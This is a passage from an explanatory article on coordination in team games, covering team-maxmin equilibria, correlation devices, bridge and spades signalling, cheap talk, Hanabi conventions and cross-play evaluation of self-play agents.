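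The typical loss may be far smaller. Basilico and colleagues tried games with random payoffs, two partners and an adversary, and found that the joint guarantee was only about 1.15 times the independent one when players had many actions. But random payoffs don't systematically reward partners for matching, as most partnership games do. They also tried structured families of games, and in one of these, a model of firms competing on price, a shared coin seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

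### Plans drawn before play

In most card games, players move several times and learn things along the way, so partners have more to agree on than a single letter. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) extended the theory to such games. A correlated team plan is a set of complete plans, one per partner, which the team draws at random before play. The adversary may know the probability of each set but not which one the team drew, and the partners don't communicate after the draw. Researchers call the resulting equilibrium TMECor, short for team-maxmin equilibrium with a correlation device.

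Celli and Gatti compare a team that can only plan in advance with one that can also talk during play, through a trusted mediator who hears what every member sees and recommends actions. In one of their games, the adversary picks one of *m* letters. One partner, the "spy", sees the letter but has nothing to decide, and the other must name it without seeing it. If the spy can talk, the team scores every time. If the partners can only plan in advance, the best chance of scoring they can guarantee is 1/*m*, because shared randomness lets them coordinate their choices but doesn't tell the second partner which letter the adversary picked.

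| What the partners can do | Guarantee in the two-letter game | Guarantee in the spy game with two letters | Cost of computing the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise independently | ¼ | ½ | NP-hard, even if each player moves only once |
| Draw a secret joint plan before play | ½ | ½ | NP-hard in general, but a linear program if each player moves only once |
| Talk during play as well | ½ | 1 | Polynomial in the size of the game tree |

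Celli and Gatti also tested random games with several moves. With two partners, one adversary and 2,048 possible outcomes, talking during play can in theory multiply the team's guarantee by 45, but in their tests it multiplied it by less than 2 on average. Like the random payoff tables, these games were not designed to make one partner's knowledge valuable to the other, so the average probably understates what bridge defenders would gain by talking.

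As with the levers, a secret coin is no help unless the partners read it the same way.

### Why the calculation is harder for a team

A poker player who gets one of twenty cards and can bet or pass has 2²⁰ complete plans, or about a million, because a plan has to cover every card. Instead of assigning a probability to each plan, the player can choose the probabilities of betting and passing with each card, which takes only forty numbers. With perfect recall this shortcut works in any game tree, because each information set can be reached by only one sequence of the player's own moves. The best strategy then comes from a linear program, which maximises a simple sum under simple constraints. The program's size grows in proportion to the tree, and computers can solve it efficiently.

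The shortcut fails for a team. If two partners each get one of twenty cards and can bet or pass, they have 2⁴⁰ joint plans, about a trillion. Eighty numbers can describe how each partner plays, but not how their choices are correlated, and the extra quarter-point in the letter game comes entirely from that correlation. If the partners randomise independently, eighty numbers are enough, but the team's score then depends on products of the partners' probabilities, so the problem is no longer linear.

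Celli and Gatti proved that finding the best correlated plan is NP-hard even for a team of two. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists. They also showed that the team never needs to mix more plans than the adversary has sequences of moves, so the difficulty lies in finding the right ones. Their algorithm builds up a short list of plans. It solves the game using only the plans on the list, finds the joint plan that would do best against the adversary's current strategy, adds it to the list, and repeats until it finds no new plan to add.

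Each search for a new plan is NP-hard, even though the adversary's strategy is fixed during the search. A lone player with perfect recall can easily work out the best reply to a known strategy, but two partners who see different things can't, so cooperation alone is enough to make the problem hard. In tests with a one-hour limit, the algorithm solved games with more than 2,000 outcomes, which is tiny for a card game.

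In 2002 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved a stronger result about pure cooperation. In their model, agents with different observations jointly control a system that changes over a number of steps, with no adversary. Finding the best joint plan is NEXP-complete even with two agents, so the problem provably has no polynomial-time solution. Part of the difference from Celli and Gatti's result comes from how the size of the problem is measured. Celli and Gatti use the size of the whole game tree, while Bernstein and colleagues use the size of a compact description of the rules, which can generate an exponentially larger tree.

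These results concern guaranteed solutions in the worst case, so a program can still play a particular game very well, as Ataraxos does in two-player Hanabi. A team can also settle for an approximate Nash equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues found a method that reaches one in polynomial time when partners act independently against one adversary, provided that the approximation needn't be extremely fine. But the method may end up at any equilibrium, including one as bad as "everybody picks A".

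According to *Team Correlated Equilibria in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games via Tree Decompositions* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022), a team game can be solved exactly in polynomial time if every move by an outsider, including the dealer, is known either to the whole team or to none of it. A deal that gives partners different private cards breaks this condition.

### A coordinator who never looks at the cards

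The combined player's trouble is forgetting private cards, so one solution is to replace it with a player who never sees them. *Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games* (Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to convert a team game into a true two-player game, building on earlier work on decentralised control. To see how the conversion works, suppose two partners are playing poker against one opponent, and each partner holds a jack, a queen or a king and can bet or pass.

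1. An imaginary coordinator takes over all the team's decisions. It knows only what both partners know, such as the bets so far.
2. When a partner has to act, the coordinator issues a prescription, which names an action for every card the partner might hold. One prescription is "bet with a jack or a king, pass with a queen".
3. The partner looks at their own card and carries out the matching part of the prescription.
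4. The coordinator sees the action and rules out the cards that don't fit. If the partner bets, the card is a jack or a king.
5. The coordinator issues the next prescription, to the other partner, with this in mind.

The coordinator has perfect recall because it never sees the partners' private cards and so never has to forget them. The opponent sees the bets but not the prescriptions, just as an ordinary poker player sees bets but not the thinking behind them. Carminati and colleagues proved that a Nash equilibrium of the coordinator's game corresponds to a best correlated plan in the original game, so standard poker algorithms can find such a plan. In actual play there is no coordinator, so the partners make its random choices together in secret beforehand, and each can then work out every prescription from the public events.

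The difficulty is that the number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the number of private states. With *A* actions and *S* possible private states, there are *A*^*S* prescriptions. If there are two actions, three possible cards give 8 prescriptions and thirteen give 8,192. In Texas hold'em a player can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, so a single choice between folding, calling and raising has 3¹³²⁶ prescriptions, a number with 633 digits. The coordinator must choose a prescription at every turn, and the game tree branches each time.

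Carminati and colleagues shrink the tree by dropping cards that earlier actions have ruled out. In a toy game, one partner saw one of three cards and made fourteen two-way choices before the other partner made one. The full conversion had about 1.9 trillion nodes, and the trimmed one had 8.4 million. The researchers also solved three-player versions of the miniature games Kuhn and Leduc poker, with two players colluding against the third. The results matched the known values, although an existing method that works directly with joint plans was faster.

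*Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* (2024) claims a far smaller conversion. Its coordinator considers the other partners' possible cards one at a time instead of using prescriptions. With thirteen cards, two actions and two partners, the paper's formulas give a growth factor of 576 over one round of team moves, instead of about 67 million. In tests on small poker games, the method ran 183 to 694 times faster. The paper also claims that the smaller game has the same equilibria as the original. That claim is difficult to reconcile with Celli and Gatti's proof, because an equivalent game that small, with a coordinator who forgets nothing, would make some NP-hard problems easy to solve. The equivalence needs independent checking.

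### Bridge defenders as a team

Carminati and colleagues list the defenders in bridge among their examples of a team that can coordinate only before play. The theory fits well, since declarer is a single adversary with perfect recall. If the defenders could talk, they would know declarer's hand exactly, because between them they see the other 39 cards (their own two hands and dummy's). Declarer would still have to guess how the defenders' 26 cards were split. How much of this the defenders can convey through the cards they play therefore matters a great deal.

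Bridge also doesn't meet Zhang and Sandholm's condition for an easy solution. Declarer's plays are public, but each defender is dealt cards that the other can't see.

In bridge, the coordinator's problem is too large to solve without simplification. After the opening lead, dummy's hand is laid face up, dummy plays a card, and then the leader's partner has to play. Judging only by the cards in public view, that partner could hold any of about 5.4 billion hands. A prescription must name a card for each one. Even if every hand offered only two choices, the number of possible prescriptions would have about 1.6 billion digits.

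Human defenders use short rules that cover all these hands at once, such as playing a high card to ask partner to continue the suit. Such a rule is a prescription, and partner interprets the card as the coordinator would, by ruling out the hands that would have called for a different one. Declarer can do the same if they know the rule. A pair could prevent this by secretly tossing a coin before each deal to decide whether a high card encourages or discourages. Partner would understand every signal, and declarer would learn nothing from the signal alone. This would be a correlated team plan, and the laws of bridge forbid it, so the defenders can use only agreements that declarer may know and whatever variation each adds independently. Their position is closer to a team-maxmin equilibrium.

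The auction is harder to fit into this theory because both sides are teams at that stage. Carminati and colleagues say their conversion could in principle handle two teams, but they tested it only with a single adversary.

### When partners want different things

All of these results assume that partners share one score. Celli and Gatti's mediator can simply tell the partners what to do, because nobody gains by disobeying. Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, examines teams whose members have different interests, such as countries negotiating a climate agreement. His main example is the game of chicken, in which each partner can dare or yield. There is also an adversary, but it has only one sensible move, so the payoffs depend on the partners:

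| | Partner 2 dares | Partner 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner 1 dares** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Partner 1 yields** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

A single player who received both scores would have both partners yield, for a total of 12. But each partner would then rather dare and get 7 instead of 6. If one dares, the total falls to 9, and if both do, it falls to 0.

A mediator can do better than either of these outcomes by advising each partner privately. Half of the time it tells both partners to yield. Otherwise it tells one partner, chosen with equal probability, to dare and the other to yield. A partner told to dare knows that the other is yielding, and has no reason to disobey. A partner told to yield knows that the other is yielding two times in three, so yielding and daring are both worth 14/3 on average and disobeying gains nothing. The partners' total averages 10.5. Zhang calls a stable arrangement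 of this kind, combined with a best reply by the adversary, a co-opetition equilibrium.

The example shows that partners with unequal interests may need to keep secrets from each other. In the letter game, both partners can know the whole plan, but here a partner who knew that both had been told to yield would dare instead.

Zhang puts the loss from ignoring the difference in interests at 10.5 in this game, assuming both partners break the agreement at the same moment. That is the worst case, because they are left with 9 if only one defects. He also shows that the loss can grow without limit, although the payoffs grow too in the games he uses for this.

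Unequal interests also make a team's strategy harder to compute. When partners share a score and each player moves once, a linear program can find the best joint plan. When partners' interests differ, finding any co-opetition equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, for which nobody knows a fast method. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total for the team is NP-hard.

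Zhang identifies one broad exception. A team can still be treated as a single player if any change in the team's payoff changes each partner's payoff in a fixed proportion. Partners who split their winnings two to one meet this condition, because neither can gain at the other's expense. The linear program then works, and the team's best plans are interchangeable against the adversary, as equilibrium strategies are in poker. But the partners have to switch plans together. In the letter game, "heads means A" and "heads means B" are equally good plans, but if each partner follows a different one, the pair scores nothing.

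## How does an action come to mean something to a partner?

Two partners who follow different but equally good plans can score nothing, so each needs to know how the other will read their actions. *Convention* (1969), by the philosopher David Lewis, explains how they can know this. In one of its examples, from the American Revolution, the sexton of a Boston church watches the British army and hangs one lantern in the belfry if the soldiers set out by land and two if they go by sea. Paul Revere sees the lanterns and warns people to expect the soldiers by that route.

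One lantern means "by land" only because the sexton hangs one when the soldiers go by land and Revere acts on it. Suppose the two routes are equally likely. The sexton can follow four rules (always one lantern, always two, or either way of matching lanterns to routes). Revere can also respond in four ways. Of the sixteen combinations, two always produce the right warning, two always produce the wrong one, and the other twelve are right half the time. Lewis called the two perfect combinations signalling systems. As with the two levers, either works equally well, but both men have to use the same one.

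People can settle on a signalling system by talking beforehand, by repeating what worked last time, or by both noticing that one option stands out. Bridge partners mostly settle on theirs by talking beforehand.

### What free messages can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if it affects the players' payoffs only through the information it carries. Saying "I've got nothing" across a poker table is cheap talk, but betting isn't, because a bet puts chips at risk.

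Cheap talk is useless between pure opponents. Suppose the sender has seen something that the receiver hasn't. The receiver can always ignore the message and choose the best uninformed action, so they can't end up with less than that action earns. But the sender can always send the same message whatever they have seen, which tells the receiver nothing, so the receiver can't end up with more either. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, states that every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the players the same payoffs as a "babbling" equilibrium. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines babbling as an equilibrium in which the sender's message doesn't depend on what they know and the receiver's action doesn't depend on the message.

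If the two players share a score, the sender can report everything truthfully and the receiver can believe it, and neither gains by doing anything else. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the players' interests only partly align, the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in.

For example, suppose the sender sees a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the receiver then picks a number. The receiver wants to match what the sender saw, but the sender wants the receiver's pick to be 0.1 higher. Each loses the square of the distance between the pick and the number they wanted. The sender can't credibly report the exact number, because if the receiver believed such reports, a sender who saw 0.5 would claim to have seen 0.6. But the sender can credibly say whether the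 number is above or below 0.3. The receiver then picks the middle of that range, either 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who saw exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two picks. A sender who saw a lower number prefers 0.15, and one who saw a higher number prefers 0.65, so the sender has no reason to lie.

The sender can credibly distinguish at most two ranges with a bias of 0.1 and at most seven with a bias of 0.01. With a bias of ¼ or more, the sender can't convey anything. The ranges shrink as the players' interests converge, and partners with identical interests can share the exact number.

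In theory, partners can communicate perfectly, but the theory doesn't specify how. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, points out that nothing in the model favours one language over another, so many different codes lead to the same outcome. Babbling, where messages carry no information, also remains an equilibrium even when the players' interests are identical. Crawford calls the choice among codes "inessential" because it doesn't change what the players can achieve, but it may determine whether two strangers who can't discuss it first achieve anything.

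People usually avoid this problem because they already share a language with literal meanings. Crawford notes that experimenters who want to study communication without a shared language find it hard to keep their subjects from using one.

### Literal and conventional meaning in one Hanabi hand

Giving a hint in Hanabi uses up a token, and the rules require the hint to be true, so it isn't quite cheap talk. Every hint therefore has a literal meaning that any player can use, even a stranger, and players can add a conventional meaning to it.

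Fukushima and colleagues work out the literal content in an example where earlier hints have narrowed one of your cards to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. In your partner's hand and the discard pile, you can see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3. Your card must be one of eight: a red 2, 3, 4 or 5, a blue 2 or 5, or one of the two blue 4s. Only the red 2 and the blue 4s would fit on a stack, so playing the card now would fail with probability 5/8.

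Now suppose the card is a blue 4 and your partner wants you to play it. No other card in your hand is a 4 or blue. If your partner names the rank, the card must be the red 4 or one of the two blue 4s, so it is playable with probability 2/3. If your partner names the colour, it must be the blue 2, the blue 5 or one of the two blue 4s, so the probability is 1/2. A partner who relied on literal content alone would therefore say "4".

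But suppose the two of you have agreed that a colour hint marks a card to play at once, and that you use rank hints for other purposes. Then "blue" makes you certain that you can play the card. Your partner's choice of hint rules out a blue 5, because under your agreement they would have named that card's rank or done something else. Without the agreement, your partner would need two hints to make you equally certain, and hint tokens are scarce.

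Neither player can introduce this convention alone. If your partner says "blue" to mean "play it" and you read the hint literally, you see about even odds that the card is playable and may well hold on to it. If you treat every colour hint as an instruction and your partner doesn't, you will sometimes lose a life on a card they were only describing. Tian and colleagues compare this to two people who are used to speaking one language, where it doesn't help for only one of them to switch, even if the other knows the new language better.

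### A code that reaches four players at once

Conventions let players convey much more through a hint than "play this card". In *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015), Cox, De Silva and colleagues developed a code for five-player Hanabi, starting from a puzzle about hats. Five people each wear a red or a blue hat and can see every hat but their own. They take turns guessing their own colours aloud. The first person says "blue" if she sees an odd number of blue hats and "red" if she sees an even number. Her guess is right only half the time. But the second person sees three of the four hats she counted, so he can work out his own colour from whether her count was odd or even. The other three can do the same, so four of the five are always right.

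The same trick works with any number of colours. *Yet Another Hat Game* (2010) numbers *q* colours from 0 to *q* − 1 and takes all sums modulo *q*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *q*. The first player is right with probability 1/*q*, and everyone else is always right.

In Hanabi, Cox and colleagues replace the colour of a player's hat with a recommended move for that player's hand. Five-player hands have four cards, so there are eight possible recommendations:

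- 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card".
- 4 to 7 mean "discard your first, second, third or fourth card".

A fixed list of priorities determines the recommendation for each hand. Playable 5s come first, then the lowest playable card, then discarding a card whose copy is already on a stack, and so on. Anyone who can see a hand can therefore work out the number that stands for its recommendation. The player giving the hint adds up her four teammates' numbers modulo 8 and signals the result through her choice of hint. A rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth player on her left means 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a colour hint to one of the same players means 4, 5, 6 or 7.

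In the article's example, the four numbers are 0, 4, 0 and 2. They add up to 6, so the player gives a colour hint to the third player on her left. The teammate whose number is 4 sees the other three hands, which total 2, and subtracts 2 from 6. That leaves 4, so he should discard his first card. The teammate whose number is 2 subtracts 4 from 6 and learns that she should play her third card. The other two each subtract 6 from 6 and learn that they should play their first cards.

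The four recommendations have 4,096 possible combinations, but the hint can signal only eight totals. Each teammate can work out their own recommendation from the total because they already know the other three. Someone who couldn't see any of the hands would learn only the total.

Cox and colleagues simulated a million games with this strategy. The average score was 23.00 out of 25, and about 16% of games were perfect. The code describes the hands as they are when the player gives the hint, so if two teammates both hold a playable red 2, both receive a recommendation to play it, and the second play fails. Players therefore follow a recommendation to play only if no card has been played since the hint, or if one card has been played and the team has made fewer than two errors. In the simulations, teams often made two errors but never a third.

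A second strategy uses the same sum, but the numbers describe cards instead of recommending moves. Each hint targets one card in every teammate's hand, the one most likely to be playable. A fixed rule divides that card's possible identities into eight groups, and the number identifies the card's group. Suppose the card could be any of sixteen, including three 1s that the team no longer needs. Those three form one group, six of the other thirteen get a group each, and the last seven share a group. If the card is one of those seven, a second hint would settle which. This strategy averaged 24.68 and got a perfect score in about 76% of games. Players who cheated by looking at their own cards and then chose moves by the same simple rules averaged 24.87.

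The second strategy also requires the players to keep track of what everyone knows that everyone knows. If you hold the only yellow 5, your four teammates can all see it, so each of them knows that their own cards can't be the yellow 5. But you can't see your card, so you don't know that they know this. If a teammate used this knowledge to build their eight groups, the groups might differ from the ones you worked out for them, and your hint would point to the wrong one. So the players build the groups only from public information, and use their private information only when they choose a move.

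A partner who has not been taught the convention cannot interpret these hints. A colour hint to the third player seems to be only about that player's cards, such as which ones are blue. That information is true, but the player who gave the hint may not care which colour she named. An untaught player in the first seat would conclude that the hint has nothing to do with them, when it recommends a move to them too.

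Things get worse when the untaught player gives a hint. The other four subtract as usual, but the total is wrong, so all four recommendations are off by the same amount. If the error is random, it is zero one time in eight. Half of the eight numbers mean "play", so the next player has about an even chance of playing a card, usually for no good reason.

Even a partner who knew the general method could not decode a hint without knowing which of the eight kinds of hint stands for which of the eight totals. There are 40,320 ways to match them, and all work equally well because the players ignore the hints' literal content. Cox and colleagues think that people could learn the first strategy with a little practice, but consider the second too complicated to use easily at a table. For either strategy, somebody has to teach the players the code before the game.

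### Signals that opponents can overhear

In bridge and spades, unlike Hanabi, opponents receive every signal too, so a team has to consider what they will do with it.

Suppose an important card is in one of two places with equal probability, and you know which. Your team gains *g* if your partner guesses correctly and loses *l* if your opponent does. If you send no signal, each guesses correctly half the time, and the team averages (*g* − *l*)/2. If you send an honest signal that both understand, both guess correctly, and the team gets *g* − *l*. The signal therefore improves your average by *g*/2 − *l*/2, where *g*/2 is the gain from informing your partner and *l*/2 is the loss from informing your opponent.

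If *l* is greater than *g*, honest signalling breaks down. You would do better to point to the wrong place, because then both players guess wrong and the team gets zero instead of a loss. Your partner knows this, so they can't trust the signal, even though you share a score. The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons called this effect subversion in their 1989 study of messages with two listeners.

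Bridge bids are more complicated, but the trade-off is similar. Many pairs open one no-trump only on a balanced hand with 15 to 17 high-card points, counting four for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen and one for a jack. The whole pack contains 40. If your partner opens one no-trump and you have ten points, you know that your side has 25 to 27, which is usually enough to try for nine tricks. You can then bid three no-trump without asking anything else.

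Without that information, you would have to guess. If your side isn't vulnerable (vulnerability raises both bonuses and penalties), taking nine tricks scores 400 in three no-trumps but only 150 in one no-trump. Taking eight tricks scores 120 in one no-trump and loses 50 in three. Compared with one no-trump, bidding three gains 250 points if you take nine tricks and loses 170 if you take eight, so it is the better bid if you expect to take nine more than about 40% of the time.

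The opponents hear the same bid. When your ten points go down on the table as dummy, a defender with nine knows that declarer and the other defender hold the remaining 21 of the forty points. Declarer has 15 to 17, so the other defender has four, five or six. The first defender can now rule out any defence that needs her partner to have two aces. If declarer had said nothing about strength, she would have known only the total of 21.

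A partnership can give away less information by asking only questions whose answers could change its bid. With the Stayman convention, for example, you ask a partner who opened one no-trump about the major suits, hearts and spades. If you both have four spades, a spade contract is often better. If your partner has no four-card major, you end up in three no-trumps anyway, but the defenders know more about declarer's hand before they choose their first lead. Suppose you find a fit one time in three, and a fit raises your chance of success by ten percentage points. Asking is then worthwhile only if the extra information lowers your chance by less than five points the rest of the time. If you have no four-card major yourself, you gain nothing by asking.

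Lying is also riskier in bridge than in poker, because a false bid misleads your partner as well as your opponents. Bridge players call this a psychic bid, and they tend to make one after their partner has passed, since a partner with a weak hand is less likely to make a serious mistake because of it. Partners can't secretly agree on a way to recognize these bids, because the opponents are entitled to know what a pair's bids mean.

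Research on computer bridge has focused more on the information a bid gives a partner than on what it reveals to opponents. Tian and colleagues developed Joint Policy Search, which changes the strategy at several decision points together, including decisions made by different partners, and calculates whether the team's result improves. It can therefore find a better convention even when neither partner would gain by switching alone. Their program beat WBridge5, which has won several computer bridge championships, by 0.63 IMPs per deal over 1,000 deals, compared with the previous best of 0.41.

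However, they scored the contracts by double-dummy analysis, which assumes that everyone can see all four hands during the play. The defenders therefore have nothing to learn from the auction, so an informative bid can't hurt the bidder in the play. The result shows that the program's partners understood each other well, but not how much their bids would have helped real defenders.

### The nil bid in spades

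In spades, a nil bid is a promise to take no tricks, and it reveals much more than most bids. If North bids nil, South learns that North has few high cards and probably few spades, and can protect North. If South leads the ace of hearts, for example, North can safely get rid of the queen under it.

East and West learn the same thing but respond in the opposite way, by holding back their high cards and leading low ones. If North has only the nine of hearts left and West leads the four, North takes the trick unless South or East plays a higher heart or a spade, which East will avoid if possible.

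A nil wins or loses 100 points, so one that succeeds with probability *p* is worth 200*p* − 100 on average. If North could instead make a safe bid of one, worth ten points, nil is better only when *p* is above 55%. Here *p* is the chance of success after South starts to help and the opponents start to attack. Each percentage point that South adds to *p* or the opponents take away changes the nil's average value by two points.

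If South has already bid, that bid can help North judge the balance. If South bid five, South probably has enough aces and kings to protect North. If South bid one, the opponents will get more out of the announcement than South will, and a hand that looks safe by itself may not be.

The opponents also risk their own contract when they try to break the nil. If they have bid six tricks, they gain 60 points by making them and lose 60 by failing, a difference of 120. Breaking the nil makes a difference of 200, so they should give up a certain six-trick contract only if that raises their chance of breaking the nil by more than 60 percentage points. Usually they will try to make their contract and break the nil, and North can count on them using some of their high cards to win tricks.

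### Measuring conventional meaning

The experienced Hanabi players whose games Fukushima and colleagues replayed failed about 26 percentage points less often than the literal content of their hints predicted. A follow-up by Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, asks which situations produce this difference and compares people with trained agents. Both studies measure the convention gap for a set of plays as

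convention gap = average literal probability of failure − actual failure rate

Suppose a player plays five cards whose literal probabilities of failure are 40%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 60%, and one of them fails. The average probability of failure is 40% and the actual failure rate is 20%, a gap of 20 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold. The shuffle must be fair, the player must use only what the rules let them see and hear, and the partner's choices must depend on the player's hidden cards only through the facts those choices disclose. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or rank meets the last condition. In more than two million simulated plays with partners who met it, the gap was −0.01 points.

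The trained agents were made with off-belief learning. This method trains a level 1 agent to read past actions only for their literal content, and each later level to interpret the actions of the level below. The agents in the table played with copies of themselves. The people were the 155 hanab.live players from the first study.

| Players | Average literal probability of failure | Actual failure rate | Convention gap (percentage points) |
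|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |

The higher levels play cards that look much riskier than level 1's, yet those cards fail less often. People take even more of these apparent risks. Fukushima and colleagues calculated that if people had always played the card with the lowest literal risk, it would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the cards they chose.

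About three-quarters of the level 5 agent's gap comes from the convention in the worked hand above, in which a colour hint means "play this card". When the agent plays a card straight after its partner has hinted the card's colour, the literal probability of failure averages 41.1%, but only 0.8% of these plays fail. They make up 40% of the agent's plays. People have almost the same gap in this situation, 40.9 points compared with the agent's 40.3.

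The same convention hurts a level 5 agent whose partner doesn't use it, because the agent mistakes hints its partner chose for other reasons for instructions. With a level 1 partner, 13.3% of the level 5 agent's plays straight after a colour hint fail. The pair averages 19.3 points, while two copies of the level 1 agent average 21.1.

### Hints about a different card

People differ most from the agents when a hint points to one card and the player responds by playing another. Hanabi players call one version of this a finesse. Suppose the red stack has reached 1, you know that one of your cards is a 3, and your partner tells you that this card is red. You can't play a red 3 yet. But if the two of you have agreed that such a hint means the card will soon be playable, you must hold the red 2. You have also agreed that the missing card is your newest one that no hint has touched, so you play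 that card although nobody has told you anything about it directly.

Fukushima and Puphal found 193 plays in which a person played a card that no hint had touched, straight after a colour hint about another card. Based on the literal content of the hints, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. That gap of about 64 percentage points compares with 6 for level 5 agents in the same situation. Plays straight after a hint about another card made up about 4% of people's plays but only 0.5% of level 5's.

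In the more common situations, people and agents were alike. Once Fukushima and Puphal excluded the situations where people had a larger gap than every level, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. So more rounds of the same training probably won't teach agents to finesse. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that an agent trained to interpret each hint as if a fixed earlier agent had given it may be unable to learn hints meant to convey something about a card they don't touch. They didn't test this by training a different kind of agent.

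The researchers tested how much the agents depended on their own conventions. When they prevented level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell from 24.1 to 22.1. The agents made many of the same plays a turn later and still rarely failed. When the researchers banned them from playing any card that they knew only by colour, the score fell by 5.8 points. Banning eight of the most important kinds of play one at a time produced losses that added up to 0.77 points, but banning all eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points, because the agents could no longer substitute one kind for another. The agents hadn't trained under these bans, so retrained agents might lose less.

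### What the gap leaves uncertain

Fukushima and Puphal interpret a positive gap as a sign of conventions but don't define it that way, because a habit of hinting at playable cards also produces one. The finesse is better evidence of a convention, because it is hard to see why anyone would play an untouched card at that moment without a rule for it. The game logs also don't show whether some players chatted or drew conclusions from how long their partner took to act.

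Partners may have conveyed information even when the gap is small, because the gap can't be larger than the literal risk of the cards played. A player who plays only cards that are certain to fit has a gap of zero, whatever their partner is signalling. A larger gap also doesn't mean better play. The people in the study had a larger gap than Level 5, but they averaged 18.5 points while Level 5 averaged 24.2.

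The human results also come from taught players, since the hanab.live community publishes the finesse as one of its conventions. Fukushima and Puphal repeated their analysis on 1,752 games that other researchers had collected and found a gap of 27.6 points, with a very similar pattern across situations. But those games came from the same website and community, and all had scored at least 13, so the agreement is weak evidence about people elsewhere.

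Pairs who had hardly played together still did well. When two players had only one game together in the collection, and neither had more than two games in total, their gap was 22.1 points, about the same as that of a level 5 agent playing with its own copy. They probably didn't work out their signals during that game, since they could have learned the same published system beforehand.

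## What happens when partners who trained separately play together?

Hanabi players who share a published system of conventions can play well with strangers. Programs trained by self-play have no such system, so researchers check what the programs have learned by pairing agents from separate training runs, a test called cross-play.

Write *J*(*a*, *b*) for the average score when agent *a* takes the first seat and agent *b* the second. If run A produced the pair A₁ and A₂, and run B produced B₁ and B₂, their cross-play score is

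XP(A, B) = ½ [*J*(A₁, B₂) + *J*(B₁, A₂)]

Researchers average the cross-play score over many pairs of training runs. The gap between this average and the average self-play score is how much partner mismatch lowers the score.

Exploitability measures how a poker strategy does against its worst possible opponent, but a worst-case test is useless for partners. A Hanabi partner who plays cards at random soon loses all three lives. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reports that even agents trained specifically to play with a random partner averaged 0.03 points out of 25. Every strategy would fail a worst-case test, so a useful test has to average scores over partners drawn from some plausible group, and the result depends on which group is chosen.

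Other runs of the same training method are the easiest group of partners to collect. Hu and colleagues, who proposed the ten-lever game, argued that if a method's own runs can't play together, its agents are unlikely to play well with agents from other methods, let alone people. A low cross-play score is therefore strong evidence against a method, stronger than a high score is in its favour.

Their paper also defined zero-shot coordination, the problem that cross-play is meant to test. In this problem, several designers, such as rival makers of self-driving cars, must build agents that will meet in situations nobody knows in advance. The designers may agree on a training method but not on the strategies it produces. The agents then play together once, with no time to retrain.

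### Two codes that clash

Hu and colleagues began with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then a leading self-play method for Hanabi. They trained twelve agents, using four network designs with three random starting points each, and ran 10,000 games for every pairing. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with each other.

To find out why, the researchers tabulated how often each move by one agent followed each possible move by its partner. One agent named the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in its hand. An agent from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Neither meaning has anything to do with the colour, but each works perfectly when an agent plays with a copy of itself. When these two agents play together and the first hints that a useless card should be discarded, the second plays a different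 card instead, which may well lose them a life.

Yu and colleagues have better evidence that mismatch between partners, rather than poor play, explains low scores. They trained thirty agents with three self-play methods and tried all 900 pairings. For each pairing, they estimated how often the new partner would have made the same move as the agent's own training partner. Cross-play scores rose almost linearly with this similarity (correlations between 0.87 and 0.91).

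The size of the problem depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. Yu and colleagues' SAD agents, which differed only in their random starting values, averaged 14.12 in cross-play, far above 2.52. Hu and colleagues raised the score to 17.65 by training SAD's network to also predict whether each of its own cards was playable, discardable or neither for certain. They think this encouraged agents to act on facts instead of private codes. Leaving out the worst of these twelve agents raised the average to 21.09, so one bad agent can lower it considerably. Cross-play figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same agents.

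### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, uses a game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. In Hanabi, the five colours can swap names, which gives 120 ways to relabel them. Ranks can't swap, because every stack has to run from 1 to 5.

Self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂) over pairs of strategies, while Other-Play maximises the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling. In practice, each agent gets its own random shuffle of the colours at the start of every training game. When one agent names blue, its partner may see a hint about red in one game and yellow in the next. A code in which blue means "play your first card" therefore doesn't work, so the agents never develop it.

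The calculation is simple in the lever game, in which nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9. Relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers among themselves but can't move the odd one. Suppose each player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *q*. Whatever preference a player has among the other nine, the shuffle spreads it evenly, so two players who both go for the nine match one time in nine. Their expected score is

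0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9

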